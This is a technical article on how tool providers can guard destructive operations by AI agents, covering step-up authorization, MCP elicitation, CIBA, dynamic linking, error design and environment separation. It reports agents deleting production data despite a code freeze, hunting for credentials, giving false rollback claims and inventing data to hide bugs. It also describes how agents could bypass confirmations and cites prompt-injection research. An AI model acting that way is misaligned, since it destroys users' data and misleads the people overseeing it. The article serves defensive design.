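1. The host sends the call with the token, whose scope is `volumes:read`.
2. The service refuses and names the missing scope:

```http
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
                  scope="volumes:delete",
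                  error_description="Deleting a volume needs more permission"
```

3. The host opens the provider's authorization page in the user's browser and requests `volumes:read` and `volumes:delete` together.
4. The user approves, and the provider's authorization server, the system that issues tokens, sends the host a new one.
5. The host repeats the call with the new token, and the service deletes the volume.

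When the service refuses an operation, it should list every scope the operation needs, so the user doesn't have to approve several times. The host should give up after a few attempts.

This is a good way to obtain permission but a poor way to confirm a single action. The host requests the new scope along with the old ones to keep its existing access. The user may think they are approving one deletion, but the new token permits any deletion until it expires. A provider can reduce the danger by giving `volumes:delete` a lifetime of a few minutes, or by accepting the token for only one deletion.

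Railway may skip its consent screen if the user has already granted an application the same or broader scopes. The application can request the screen every time, but a provider that wants a person to approve each deletion can't rely on the software it is trying to check to make that request.

Step-up also never starts if the original token already permits the action. PocketOS's account token would have passed the check in step 2, so the provider has to leave permission to delete out of the tokens it issues for ordinary work.

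### Asking for a recent login

A scope determines what an agent may do, but it doesn't show whether the user is still present. WorkOS's *MCP* (2026) describes an agent that calls `delete_production_database` with a permission the user granted three hours earlier. The token is valid, so the deletion goes ahead even if the user has left.

Bertocci and Campbell (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Step Up Authentication Challenge Protocol*, address this problem in an internet standard also known as RFC 9470. One of their examples is a shop whose API demands a stronger login for purchases above a certain price. The exchange resembles the one above, but the refusal asks for a login instead of a scope:

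```http
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer max_age="300",
                  error="insufficient_user_authentication",
                  error_description="Log in again to delete this volume"
```

Here `max_age` requires the user to have actively logged in within the last 300 seconds, and `acr_values` can require a particular kind of login. The host passes these requirements to the authorization server, the user logs in again, and the new token records when and how they logged in. The service checks that record when the host repeats the call.

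Refreshing a token doesn't change the recorded login time, so an agent can't use it to make an old login look recent. If the user can't log in the required way, the authorization server should return an error. Otherwise the host might keep receiving tokens that the service would reject.

MCP's authorization rules don't include this standard. WorkOS warns that developers may confuse the two procedures because both are called "step-up". A host that responded to a stale login by requesting broader scopes would gain more access because nobody was watching. WorkOS sells login software and benefits if providers worry about this, but the two procedures do differ, and MCP's list of supported standards confirms the omission.

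A recent login doesn't prove that the user knows about the deletion. Someone who logged in four minutes ago to read an invoice satisfies a rule that requires a login within the last 300 seconds, even if they know nothing about the deletion.

Providers also can't assume that hosts handle even scope step-up correctly. WunderGraph's *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization* tested it with an example client from the official TypeScript development kit and found that it wasn't a solved problem yet. In a Cursor forum report, *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope*, a user had to log out and start again because the application offered no way to approve more access during a session.

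### Questions during a tool call

MCP also has a mechanism called elicitation, which lets a server send the user a question before it finishes a particular call. In earlier versions of the protocol, the server sent the question while the original call stayed open. This was awkward for services that run on many machines, because the answer had to reach the machine that sent the question.

The July 2026 specification ends the first request and starts another. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) defines the new format. If an agent asks to delete three files, the server could return:

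```json
{
  "resultType": "input_required",
  "requestState": "(protected text)",
  "inputRequests": {
    "approve_deletion": {
      "method": "elicitation/create",
      "params": {
        "mode": "form",
        "message": "Permanently delete these three files?",
        "requestedSchema": {
          "type": "object",
          "properties": {
            "confirmed": { "title": "Yes, delete them", "type": "boolean" }
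          },
          "required": ["confirmed"]
        }
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The host shows the question and collects the answer. It then resends the original call with the answer and an exact copy of `requestState`. That field holds whatever the server needs to continue, so any of the provider's machines can complete the call.

The server has to check both the user's action and the value of `confirmed` before it deletes the files. A user can accept, decline or cancel, but "accept" only means that they submitted the form. If they left the confirmation box unticked, the action is still "accept" but `confirmed` is false, and a server that checked only the action would delete the files anyway.

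### Why the server has to protect requestState

The state a server saves for later use passes through software that the provider doesn't control. The May announcement of the release candidate (Model Context Protocol, 2026) gives an example `requestState` in base64. The string looks meaningless, but anybody can decode it to `{"step":1,"files":["a","b","c"]}`.

*Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Körbächer, 2026) gives an example in which a client changes the step from 1 to 2 and the list of files to `/etc/passwd`, a system file. If the server accepts the edited text without checking it, it treats the deletion as confirmed and deletes a file that it never showed the user.

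The specification therefore requires protection whenever the state affects permissions, access to data or what the server does next. A common method is a message authentication code, which the server calculates from the state with a secret key and attaches to it. When the state comes back, the server repeats the calculation, and the two codes won't match if the state has been edited. The code doesn't hide the state's contents, so a server that puts private information in the state also has to encrypt it.

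Someone could still use genuine state with the wrong user or call. The specification therefore recommends that the protected part include the user's identity, a short expiry time and a digest of the original request (a short code that changes if the request does), so that the server can reject such misuse.

None of this stops the same caller from sending the same approved request twice before it expires. Suppose a user approves emptying a folder, the agent empties it and adds new files, and the host then repeats the old request. The server would empty the folder again, deleting the new files. For destructive operations, the server has to keep its own record of used approvals.

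### A form answered by the host doesn't prove that a person agreed

Protecting `requestState` prevents changes to the server's notes, but the answer is new text that the host writes. The host sends the same `"confirmed": true` whether it shows the user a dialog or accepts everything automatically.

Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) allows both, since it describes the host as collecting the answer "from the user or other sources". It doesn't prescribe a particular interface, and it recommends but doesn't require that hosts have user approval controls. The server can't strengthen the form by asking for a password, because the specification forbids servers from requesting passwords and other secrets this way.

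Forms are still useful against ordinary mistakes. If the host displays them honestly, the user answers them instead of the model, and can catch a mistake such as choosing the wrong folder. But a coding agent with a shell and a copy of the access token can bypass the host by sending the first request with curl, reading the question and answering yes itself. An agent that had already gone looking for a token could easily treat the question as one more step in the API.

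### Sending the user to the provider's own page

URL mode, added to the protocol in November 2025, lets the user answer outside the host. Barbettini and Dawson proposed it for passwords, payments and similar interactions that shouldn't pass through the host. The server returns a web address instead of a form. The host must show the user the full address, get their consent and open the page in a way that prevents the host and the model from reading it or what the user types.

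The host then reports "accept", which now means only that the user agreed to open the page. The user gives the actual answer on the provider's website, and the server looks it up in its own records when the host repeats the call. A host that accepted everything automatically still couldn't complete the call, because those records would contain no approval.

Opening the link must not be enough to approve the operation, because an agent could open it too. The specification forbids links that give access without a login, and it requires the server to check who has opened the page. In its example, a malicious user, Alice, starts a request and tricks another customer, Bob, into opening her link. Bob believes he is connecting his own account, but the server attaches his access to Alice's session. To prevent this, the server can check that the person logged in to the browser is the same person whose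 agent started the request.

It isn't entirely clear whether URL mode is meant for confirmations. Under the specification, servers must not use it to authorize users' access to the servers themselves. WorkOS reads this as a ban on replacing the normal login, so a server could still ask an authorized user to confirm something, but it notes that the specification doesn't define the boundary. This reading seems reasonable, since the user's identity and permissions still come from the normal login.

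Host support is a more practical obstacle. Vercel, a web hosting company, reports that the choice between forms and URLs currently depends largely on which the host supports. A server may use only the modes that a host declares. If a destructive tool needs URL mode and the host lacks it, Körbächer advises refusing cleanly. Falling back to a form would let any caller avoid the stronger check by claiming not to support URL mode.

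### Approval on a separate device

Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) suits an agent that runs on a server while its user is elsewhere, with no browser window for a host to open. Fernandez, Walter and colleagues (2021), in *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow*, designed it for situations such as a bank teller verifying a customer's identity or a shopper using a phone to approve a payment at a till.

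The software that needs the user's approval sends a request directly to the identity provider, the service that handles the user's logins. The request identifies the user, for instance by phone number. The identity provider replies at once with a reference number and contacts the user's phone. The user logs in there and approves or refuses. The software can check for the answer at intervals, or the identity provider can notify it when the user has answered.

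The request can include a short binding message, such as "K7-42", which appears on both the phone and the device where the request began so that the user can match the two. The message is a poor place to describe the operation if the agent's software sends the request, because the agent could write "delete old test data" for an operation on a production database. The tool provider can avoid this by sending the request itself, with a description taken from its own records.

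An agent that keeps asking for confirmation could also wear the user down. CIBA can optionally require the user to supply a secret code before the identity provider sends a prompt to their phone, but this only helps if the agent doesn't know the code.

### Tying the approval to the exact operation

Even a fingerprint on a separate phone is of little use if the agent can obtain approval for one operation and use it for another. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) requires European banks to prevent this in payments through dynamic linking. The bank has to make the payer aware of the amount and the recipient, and the resulting code works only for that amount and recipient. The bank may accept each code only once.

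For a batch of payments, the code covers the total amount and the named recipients. This is a useful model for bulk operations by agents. A person can approve the deletion of 12 listed customers in one step, and the approval covers only those 12.

A tool provider can apply the same rule by storing the operation, its arguments and the user's identity with each approval. WorkOS recommends saving a digest of the arguments. It also advises requiring a fresh login and making each approval short-lived and usable only once.

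OAuth has a standard way to carry such details. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, also known as RFC 9396, observe that a scope can express "read access to the profile" but not "transfer 45 euros to Merchant A". They add a field named `authorization_details`, whose contents each API defines for itself. A hosting company could define a type for deletions:

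```json
{
  "type": "volume_deletion",
  "actions": ["delete"],
  "identifier": "vol-7f21",
  "volume_name": "customers-main",
  "environment": "production"
}
```

The authorization server shows the user these details and, if the user approves, issues a token that contains them. The API then checks each call against the token, so the agent can't use it to delete a different volume. The details can also be included in a CIBA request, which displays them on the user's phone.

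The host normally writes these details, so the provider has to check them against its own data. If an agent mistakenly believes that `vol-7f21` belongs to staging, the request may repeat the mistake, and the user would approve deleting the production database because the deletion looks harmless. A draft standard, *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026), could make this less likely. It proposes that a service refuse an inadequate request with the error `insufficient_authorization_details` and, optionally, return the exact details the host should request, so that the description comes from the service that owns the volume.

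Dynamic linking guarantees that the action carried out is the one the person approved, but it can't help a person who doesn't understand what they are approving. Crane might well have approved the PocketOS deletion if the confirmation page had shown only the volume's identifier. The page should also show facts the user can judge, such as the volume's name, its environment and when somebody last wrote to the volume.

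### Payments by agents in 2026

Payment companies are now adapting these rules to purchases by agents. Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops login standards, writes that today's payment infrastructure assumes a human is present at checkout. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, instead relies on signed records called mandates. A Checkout Mandate fixes what the agent is buying, and a linked Payment Mandate covers the payment.

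When the user is present, the shopping agent prepares both mandates but can't sign them. According to an explainer by Eco, it passes them to a "Trusted Surface", an interface with no agent, which shows them to the user and collects the signature. The merchant later checks that the checkout matches the one it created. This extends dynamic linking to cover the goods as well as the amount and the recipient. The signed records can also serve as evidence if the user disputes the purchase.

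Google has since donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance and added a "Human Not Present" mode, in which an agent pays based on earlier instructions. Google gives the example of buying limited tickets the moment they go on sale. PPC Land, which dates the release to 28 April 2026, calls this a materially different trust model from anything payment networks were built to handle.

A user who gives approval in advance approves a range of purchases instead of one. An instruction such as "one ticket to the June concert, at most $150" rules out a $1,500 ticket, but the agent could still buy a seat behind a pillar. Approval in advance therefore works more like a narrow credential than a confirmation, and its protection depends on how tightly the user wrote the limits.

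### Agents that work unattended

Many people use agents so they don't have to be present. If a service requires approval at 3 a.m., a nightly job may stop until morning or fail. MCP's authorization rules allow an agent acting on its own behalf to abandon a call instead of requesting the additional permission it needs (step-up authorization), which is safe but leaves the work undone.

Providers can avoid most of these interruptions. An operation with a reliable undo period, such as Railway's volume deletion, rarely needs approval. Irreversible work that must run unattended can use a separate credential with its own limits, such as one that can erase only databases marked as temporary. Providers can then require approval only for the few operations that neither an undo period nor a limit makes acceptable.

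When approval is still necessary, the agent can leave the deletion pending and continue with other work, because under the July specification the first request ends before the user decides. However, `requestState` is protected by a short expiry, and a user who is asleep can't answer within ten minutes. The provider can instead store the pending operation on its own servers for about a day. It should then check the data again before acting, because the volume that was unused at 3 a.m. may be in use by 9 a.m.

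### People who approve without reading

The other common objection is that people click "Approve" out of habit. Frequent prompts encourage this. By default, openapi-mcp asks about every PUT, POST and DELETE request, including harmless ones such as creating a draft. Bertocci and Campbell also warn that strict login requirements can cause frequent prompts if the host uses the same token for routine work.

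European payment rules deal with this by exempting low-risk payments. A bank may skip the stronger check for a remote payment of up to €30, as long as the payments since the last check total at most €100 or number at most five. The running limit matters for agents because the models in Yu and colleagues' simulated bank split forbidden transfers into smaller ones. A bank can also skip the stronger check for recipients on the customer's trusted list, but adding someone to the list requires it. Similarly, an agent shouldn't be able to turn off prompts for a tool or add an address to a list of approved addresses.

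Asking less often reduces the burden but doesn't necessarily make each prompt more informative. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent makes 200 changes a day, one in 1,000 of them is a mistake, and the provider asks only about the four each day that are irreversible. If mistakes are equally common among those four, the user still sees 999 correct requests for each wrong one. The provider should therefore also consider how unusual a request is. The European rules let banks exempt somewhat larger payments when their analysis finds low risk, with no abnormal spending pattern or suspicious location. A hosting company could let an agent delete a test database it created an hour ago and ask only when the target has live traffic.

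The provider should also enforce a user's refusal. MCP distinguishes a user who declines from one who closes the window, but it allows a server to ask again on later attempts. An agent may retry after a refusal, and a tired user may eventually accept. After an explicit refusal, the service can block that operation on that object for a few hours, or until the user reopens the request on the provider's site.

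## Tool descriptions, error messages and responses that steer agents away from mistakes

A model gets its information about a tool mainly from the text of the tool's description and responses. The Model Context Protocol calls tools "model-controlled", meaning that the model selects which one to use. The provider influences that choice mainly through this text.

Small changes to a tool's description can visibly change an agent's behavior. When Anthropic launched web search for Claude, the model kept adding "2025" to its searches, which skewed the results. Anthropic fixed this by rewording the tool's description. It advises developers to describe a tool as they would to a new colleague, explaining unusual terms and how resources relate to each other.

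Anthropic developed this advice by testing tools for its own Slack and Asana workspaces. It gave Claude realistic tasks with checkable answers, passed the transcripts to Claude Code to improve the tools, and measured the results on tasks it had set aside. This improved even tools that its researchers had written with care. It also credits better descriptions for Claude Sonnet 3.5's then-leading score on SWE-bench Verified, though it gives no error counts. The tests measured completed tasks, so they provide little evidence of how much damage better wording prevents.

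### One tool before and after

Suppose a hosting company offers agents a tool that deletes old snapshots, which are saved copies of a database. The first version looks like this:

```json
{
  "name": "cleanup",
  "description": "Cleans up old snapshots.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "id": { "type": "string" },
      "age": { "type": "number" }
    },
    "required": ["id"]
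  }
}
```

Suppose a tool for deleting database snapshots takes an ID and an `age`. It returns `true` when it succeeds and "Error 403: Forbidden" when it refuses. An agent that wants to delete snapshots older than 30 days would probably set `age` to 30. If the service counts in hours, it deletes nearly all the snapshots. The agent also can't tell what happens if it leaves out `age`, whether the ID belongs to a production database, or whether anyone can restore the snapshots.

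A better version answers these questions:

```json
{
  "name": "delete_old_snapshots",
  "description": "Deletes snapshots of one database to free storage. Does not change the database itself. Always keeps the 3 newest snapshots. Deleted snapshots can be restored with restore_snapshots for 7 days and are then erased. Production databases also need the account owner's approval.",
  "inputSchema": {
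    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "database_name": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "A name from list_databases, such as orders-staging"
      },
      "environment": {
        "type": "string",
        "enum": ["staging", "production"],
        "description": "Must match the database's real environment"
      },
      "older_than_days": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 7 }
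    },
    "required": ["database_name", "environment", "older_than_days"]
  }
}
```

Suppose the agent wrongly believes that `orders-main` is a staging database. The service compares the two arguments with its own records and refuses:

```json
{
  "type": "https://api.example.com/problems/wrong-environment",
  "title": "The database is in a different environment.",
  "status": 409,
  "detail": "orders-main is a production database, but the request specified staging. Nothing was deleted. Use list_databases to find the staging database.",
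  "requested_environment": "staging",
  "actual_environment": "production"
}
```

The refusal gives the cause, confirms that nothing changed and suggests a read-only call. It includes the real environment because, in Zheng and colleagues' tests, models rarely repeated a blocked change after being given the failed condition and its current value. An agent could still change `environment` to "production" in response, so the service also requires the owner's approval in production.

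After the agent finds the right database, the service returns:

```json
{
  "result": "deleted",
  "database_name": "orders-staging",
  "environment": "staging",
  "deleted_snapshots": ["2026-10-05", "2026-10-12", "2026-10-19",
                        "2026-10-26", "2026-11-02"],
  "remaining_snapshots": 4,
  "restorable_until": "2026-12-12T09:00:00Z",
  "undo": "Call restore_snapshots with deletion_id del-318"
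}
```

The agent can now report exactly what it deleted, and the user can reverse it without searching the documentation.

The code behind this text provides most of the protection. The service has to keep the three newest snapshots and make restoration work for seven days, or the description will encourage agents to take risks they shouldn't. The provider should also set the tool's annotations to match.

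A more detailed response takes up more of the model's context. Anthropic suggests letting agents choose between concise and detailed responses, and in its Slack example the concise response used 72 tokens instead of 206. But it left out the identifiers that later calls needed. Every response from a tool that deletes things, however short, should therefore include whatever the agent needs to undo the deletion.

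### Structured errors

The refusal above uses a format from *Problem Details for HTTP APIs* (Nottingham, Wilde and Dalal, 2023), an internet standard also known as RFC 9457. The `type` field contains a web address that identifies the kind of problem, `title` summarises that kind of problem, and `detail` explains this particular occurrence. An optional `instance` field identifies the occurrence for later reference, and services can add their own fields, such as `actual_environment`.

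Under the standard, programs should recognise a problem by its `type` and shouldn't extract information from `detail`, so the provider can reword `detail` for models without breaking older software. The explanation should help the caller correct the problem without exposing the service's internal workings to attackers. Pinecone, a database company, gives precise errors only to callers authorised to reach the resource and a generic refusal to everyone else.

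MCP has no standard equivalent for failed tool calls. In *Can MCP Clients Decide What to Do After Failure?*, Mehan (2026) sent low-risk bad requests, such as calls to tools that didn't exist, to ten public servers and produced 21 failures. Software could recognise 18 of the failures from the typed fields alone, but could not identify the specific cause of any. The response text gave the cause in 19 cases. None of the results indicated whether it was safe to repeat the call. The sample was small and left out timeouts, where this information matters most.

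A provider can put the RFC 9457 fields in an MCP result's structured content and repeat the explanation as text, which the model can still read if the host ignores the fields, as some will. But if the server reports a bad argument as a protocol error, the host's client software may handle the error itself, and the model may not see the text. Model Context Protocol's *input validation errors as tool execution errors*, an accepted proposal, has servers report such mistakes as tool failures so that the model receives the message and can correct its call.

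### Next steps an agent can take

Many error messages are written for developers. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (Xu and Wu, 2026) examined 3,001 messages from 150 popular MCP servers. In 62 of the 67 messages that suggested a fix for a credential problem, the fix was to run a terminal command, change a configuration or open a web page, and many agents cannot do any of these.

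They then tested five OpenAI models on 168 tasks in which a tool call failed. The agents could only use the tools provided. The table shows how often they recovered from three kinds of failure, on average:

| Failure | Cause alone | Vague or unusable next step | Next step naming a tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expired credentials | 82% | 45% ("Please run: reddit-mcp-buddy --auth") | 84% |
| Rate limit | 5% | 6% ("Wait before retrying.") | 88% |
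| Missing permission | 0% | 28% ("Please re-authorize to continue.") | 53% |

The terminal command reduced recovery most for GPT-6 Astra, the largest model tested, from 75% to 6%. The model usually asked the user to reconnect or sign in, although it had a login tool. Xu and Wu suggest that newer models take written instructions more literally, which is consistent with guidance from OpenAI and Anthropic. If so, careless error text will cause more trouble as models improve.

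Agent builders can't rewrite other companies' servers, but they can filter what reaches the model. When Xu and Wu had a small model delete the suggested steps from messages about expired credentials, the recovery rate rose from 45% to 82% for the terminal command. The same filter would be harmful for rate limit messages, because agents rarely recovered from rate limits without a useful suggestion.

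The wording of the error message made little difference when the problem was in the agent's own call, such as a missing argument. In those cases, the recovery rate stayed within four percentage points of the rate with the message "Operation failed." A provider with limited time should therefore start by improving the messages for errors whose cause the agent can't see in its own request.

Pinecone measures how easily agents can use an API by counting the model's turns before its first successful call and the share of tasks it completes unattended. In three trials on Pinecone's own API, Claude Sonnet 5 started with an API key but no documentation. All three succeeded, with a median of six turns before the first successful call. One agent used the web API directly and needed three turns. The other two used Pinecone's Python library and spent nearly half their turns trying to work out from uninformative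 errors how to call its functions.

Pinecone sells the products it tested and calls these trials a "smoke test, not science". The metrics are still useful for finding confusing messages, but they don't measure safety. A tool that let an agent erase a production database on its first attempt would get a perfect score for the number of turns taken. Providers should also test how often agents choose the wrong target and whether they stop after a refusal.

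### Explaining a refusal or stopping the agent

Software that detects a dangerous call can end the agent's run, or it can block the call and explain why. Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSafe*, compared these approaches using a model they had trained to check each tool call before it ran. In one test, GPT-4o agents worked on ordinary tasks while reading material that contained planted instructions:

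| Safeguard | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.2% | 26.9% |
| Stop the agent | 1.0% | 20.8% |
| Explain and let it continue | 1.2% | 42.8% |

Explaining was almost as safe as stopping and let agents complete about twice as many tasks. The stopping system also used a separate input filter, which may have contributed to the difference.

The content of the explanation mattered too. In a test with Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model, attacks succeeded 86.5% of the time without the safeguard, 26% when the agent received only a safety rating, and 7% when it also received an analysis of the request and of any link to planted instructions.

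A tool provider can't copy this system exactly, because the checking model read the whole conversation and a service receives only the call. But a service can explain the facts it has, such as which environment the database is in. Mou and colleagues warn that agents sometimes don't take in the feedback, so the service has to keep blocking the call if the agent tries again.

### Telling a blocked agent about an override

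Suppose the snapshot tool had a `force` argument that skipped the owner's approval. Mentioning `force` in the refusal would help an agent with a legitimate reason to continue, and might keep it from looking for a worse workaround, as the agent at PocketOS did.

Agents are likely to treat a suggestion in an error message as permission to follow it. In Xu and Wu's missing-permission test, agents usually gave up unless the message included a way to proceed. Logging in was the correct response there, but a refusal that mentioned `force` could easily lead agents to carry out a deletion that the refusal was meant to prevent.

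The provider should put the override where the agent can't use it, such as on an approval page that requires the owner to log in. If the provider only left `force` out of the message, the agent could still find it in the schema or the documentation.

The refusal can then mention it openly: "The account owner can approve this deletion on the Approvals page. Tell the user and do not retry." GPT-6 Astra's habit of handing the problem back to the user was unhelpful when the model had a login tool, but it would be the right response here. The message shouldn't include a command that performs the override, because a coding agent may have a terminal to run it in, and the service can't tell whether it does.

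### Success messages that mislead

A false or incomplete response is a safety fault because the agent plans its next call around it. In August 2026, a Railway customer reported in *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (alfer-svg, 2026) that every method of deleting an unused storage volume seemed to succeed but left the volume in place. The API returned `true` twice, the dashboard showed one resource as removed, and the command-line program printed that the volume was gone. The customer also attached the volume to a temporary service and then deleted the service, but the volume remained.

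Railway's automated reply explained that one of the deletion attempts had worked. Railway had scheduled the volume for permanent deletion after its 48-hour recovery window, and the volume would appear in lists until then. The safeguard was working, but the responses didn't tell the customer about the delay.

An agent in this position would probably list the volumes to check its work and find the target still there. It might repeat the call, which would do no harm. It might also try something broader, such as deleting the environment that contained the volume, or conclude that it had used the wrong identifier. The unused volume was called `postgres-volume-R-MM`, and the same project had a live production volume called `postgres-volume`. The customer knew to leave the live volume alone, but an agent that thought it had used the wrong identifier might delete it.

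A better response would state that the volume is scheduled for deletion, when it will be deleted, and that it will remain in lists until then. The list should show the same status, since an agent may check it in a later session. If the agent repeats the deletion, the service should return the original deadline instead of another `true`.

Other responses can mislead agents in similar ways:

- In three of Mehan's 21 failures, the text reported an error but the typed result didn't. A host that checked only the typed result would record a success.
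- In one of Pinecone's trials, a search immediately after a write returned nothing until the agent tried again. An agent could conclude that the write had failed and repeat it.
- A list that stops at 20 items without a warning looks complete. Pinecone recommends a notice such as "Showing 20 of 1,340 results", with advice on narrowing the search.

Providers should be equally precise about recovery, giving the exact deadline for restoring data and the name of the restore tool so that the model has less to guess. Replit's coding agent once wrongly told a user that a rollback wouldn't work, and a user who believes such a claim may not try to recover the data.

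### How tool schemas weaken refusals

Accurate wording can't fix every problem with a schema. In *Tool Specifications Matter* (July 2026), Pan, Yang and colleagues found that the schema's format can itself make models less likely to refuse harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B refused 58% of such requests as a chatbot but only 3% as an agent with tools.

To find the cause, Pan and colleagues measured how well the model's internal activity distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.93 for the chatbot and 0.74 for the agent. Rewriting the tool schemas as plain text, with the same information about what each tool did, raised the agent's score to 0.89. Keeping the schema format but replacing the meaningful words with nonsense raised it only to 0.78. Two other small open models showed a similar pattern. Pan and colleagues suggest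 that training may have taught models to associate schemas with taking action.

SafeKeep has the model first judge whether each request is safe, using plain-text tool descriptions. If the model considers the request safe, the agent continues with the original schemas. Across four models, this raised the refusal rate for harmful requests from 23.8% to 70.6% and cut the success rate of planted instructions from 25.6% to 2.5%. The plain-text format made a large difference, since the same check with ordinary schemas raised refusals only to 45.0%.

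SafeKeep appears to make agents worse at handling harmless requests, which these averages don't show. Half of the requests in the refusal test were harmless, and the published accuracy figures imply that agents handled about 98% of those correctly without SafeKeep but only 89% with it. An agent builder would need to decide whether that drop is acceptable for its users.

Tool providers can't apply this remedy themselves, because they don't control how the agent's software presents schemas to the model. The study also concerns requests that are harmful from the start, so it doesn't show that schemas make an agent more likely to delete the wrong database by accident.

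### Descriptions that change or manipulate

A user may approve a server after reading its tool descriptions, but those descriptions can change later. The NSA warns that a trusted MCP server can often gain new capabilities or access to more data without further approval. Users are often unaware of both malicious changes and routine improvements.

Hosts can reduce this risk by storing the definitions that the user approved and asking for approval again when they change. To avoid constant prompts, a host could ignore spelling corrections but show the user any new argument, or any new claim about the tool's effects. Honest providers can publish changes in advance and test them with agents, since even a well-meant rewrite may change which tool a model chooses.

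A malicious server can also use its descriptions and responses to manipulate an agent. According to the NSA, researchers showed that one server's descriptions could lead an agent to expose data from a different, trusted server. The agency recommends treating all tool output as untrusted, even from components the organisation has already checked.

A hostile server connected to the same agent could send the model instructions to ignore the snapshot tool's warnings, even if the provider's own descriptions are accurate. The limits the hosting company enforces on its own server would still hold.

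## Separate development and production environments for coding agents

The snapshot tool compared the agent's `environment` argument with the service's own records and rejected the request if they didn't match. A provider can go further by issuing a credential that works in only one environment, so that the agent doesn't have to specify one and risk getting it wrong.

Besides staging and production, software companies commonly keep a development environment, where programmers and agents write and try out code before the company tests the finished change in staging. Coding agents especially need an environment where failures do little harm, because they work by running code, reading the errors and trying again.

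### What separation requires

Two databases with different names aren't necessarily separate. Four things have to differ between the environments:

| What must differ | Test | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The agent's changes go to its own copy | A test that empties a table empties the live one |
| Credentials | No key the agent can reach can change production | The agent finds or picks the wrong key |
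| Network reach | Production refuses connections from the agent's machine | A leaked production password works there |
| Promotion path | A change reaches production only through a process the agent can't complete alone | The agent releases its own mistake |

An agent can't directly damage production if none of the credentials it can reach, including any in forgotten files, lets it change a production database from the machine it works on. Network limits reduce the number of databases the agent can change with a given credential, without changing the credential itself. This helps when a production password turns up somewhere unexpected. The promotion path needs its own protection, because a harmful change can reach production through it even if the agent never holds a production credential.

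### The Replit deletion

Replit is a service that builds and hosts applications from instructions in ordinary language. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded a community for software businesses called SaaStr, was posting on X about trying to build an application with Replit's agent.

Fortune reported that Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze", meant to prevent any change to live systems. According to heise's *Artificial intelligence*, a file named replit.md also contained instructions for the agent to make no changes without explicit permission and to show every proposed change first. The agent still ran the command `npm run db:push`. Such commands change a database's structure to match the code and can delete any data that no longer fits, according to Madden (2026) in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, on the blog of the database tool Prisma. The command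 reached live data because Replit at the time used the same database for previews, testing and production.

The agent's explanation, that it "panicked" when the database appeared empty, is as weak as the one Crane got from his agent. It is also odd, because an empty database has little to delete. The deletion itself is better established, since Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data while working in development. He called this unacceptable.

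The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible and that no automatic backups existed. Both statements were wrong, and Lemkin recovered the data from a backup. The Stack suggested that Lemkin should have read Replit's quick-start guide, which already described a rollback that also reversed database changes. He could have checked, but people who build software by talking to an agent will naturally ask the agent how to repair it.

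Accounts of the loss seem to conflict. Fortune reported that the deletion wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The Stack called "production" a grand term for a quickly built pet project. Lemkin's own description, as heise reports it, fits both accounts because the data was real but the application was a demo. Separately, the agent had invented data and reports earlier in the project to hide bugs. Lemkin got the records back, so his lasting loss was mainly time, about 100 hours according to heise. The agent's claim to have destroyed "months of work" was probably another exaggeration.

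Masad announced that Replit had begun automatically separating development and production databases to prevent such deletions "categorically". He also promised staging environments, better rollback, and a mode in which users could plan with the agent without risking their code. In the planning mode, software would enforce a code freeze. The database separation went further because it would protect live data even while the agent could make changes.

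### One variable name, two databases

An application usually finds its database through an environment variable, a named setting that the program reads when it runs. On Replit, this variable is `DATABASE_URL`, and it contains the database's address and password. According to Replit's documentation, the variable points to the development database in the workspace, where the agent runs, and to the production database in the published application.

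The same code therefore works unchanged in both environments. If the agent ran `npm run db:push` in the workspace today, the command would read `DATABASE_URL` and alter the development database. It could still erase a day's test data, but not Lemkin's live records.

Separate credentials protect the production database much better than an instruction to leave it alone. To obey the instruction, the agent has to remember it, recognise that it covers the command in question, and know which database the command will affect. A reply in *Agent decides (again) to wipe entire DB*, a thread on Cursor's forum, says that users have written explicit rules against deleting the database and that agents have ignored them. An agent with separate credentials for development can't delete the production database even if it fails at all three.

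However, an agent investigating a fault often needs to see live data. Replit lets the agent read production data through a replica, a read-only copy that the service keeps up to date. The agent can look up a customer's broken order but can't change it. Very recent orders may take a moment to appear, so the agent could wrongly conclude that one was missing.

The protection covers only the database that Replit manages. If a user has stored the address of an outside database in the project's secrets, which Replit's agent can inspect, the application may use that database instead in both environments. A user can also copy the production address from the settings page, and Replit warns against pasting it into a chat because it includes the password. Either route could put a production credential back in *K*.

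### How changes reach production

Separation has to let improvements through, or nobody could update a live application. A schema change alters a database's structure, for example by adding a column, and a migration is the set of commands that carries it out. When a user publishes a new version, the change goes through several steps:

1. Replit compares the structures of the two databases and generates a migration.
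2. It flags any change that could remove data.
3. The user can open a preview, a temporary copy of production with the changes applied, and try the application there.
4. The user approves, and Replit changes the production database.

Suppose the agent renames the column `phone` to `mobile` in development. Comparing the structures of the development and production databases shows the same difference as if the agent had deleted `phone` and added an empty column called `mobile`. Replit therefore asks the user in the publishing window whether this is a rename. If the user doesn't confirm that it is, production loses the phone numbers, so the safety of the data depends on how carefully the user reads the question, even though the agent made no mistake.

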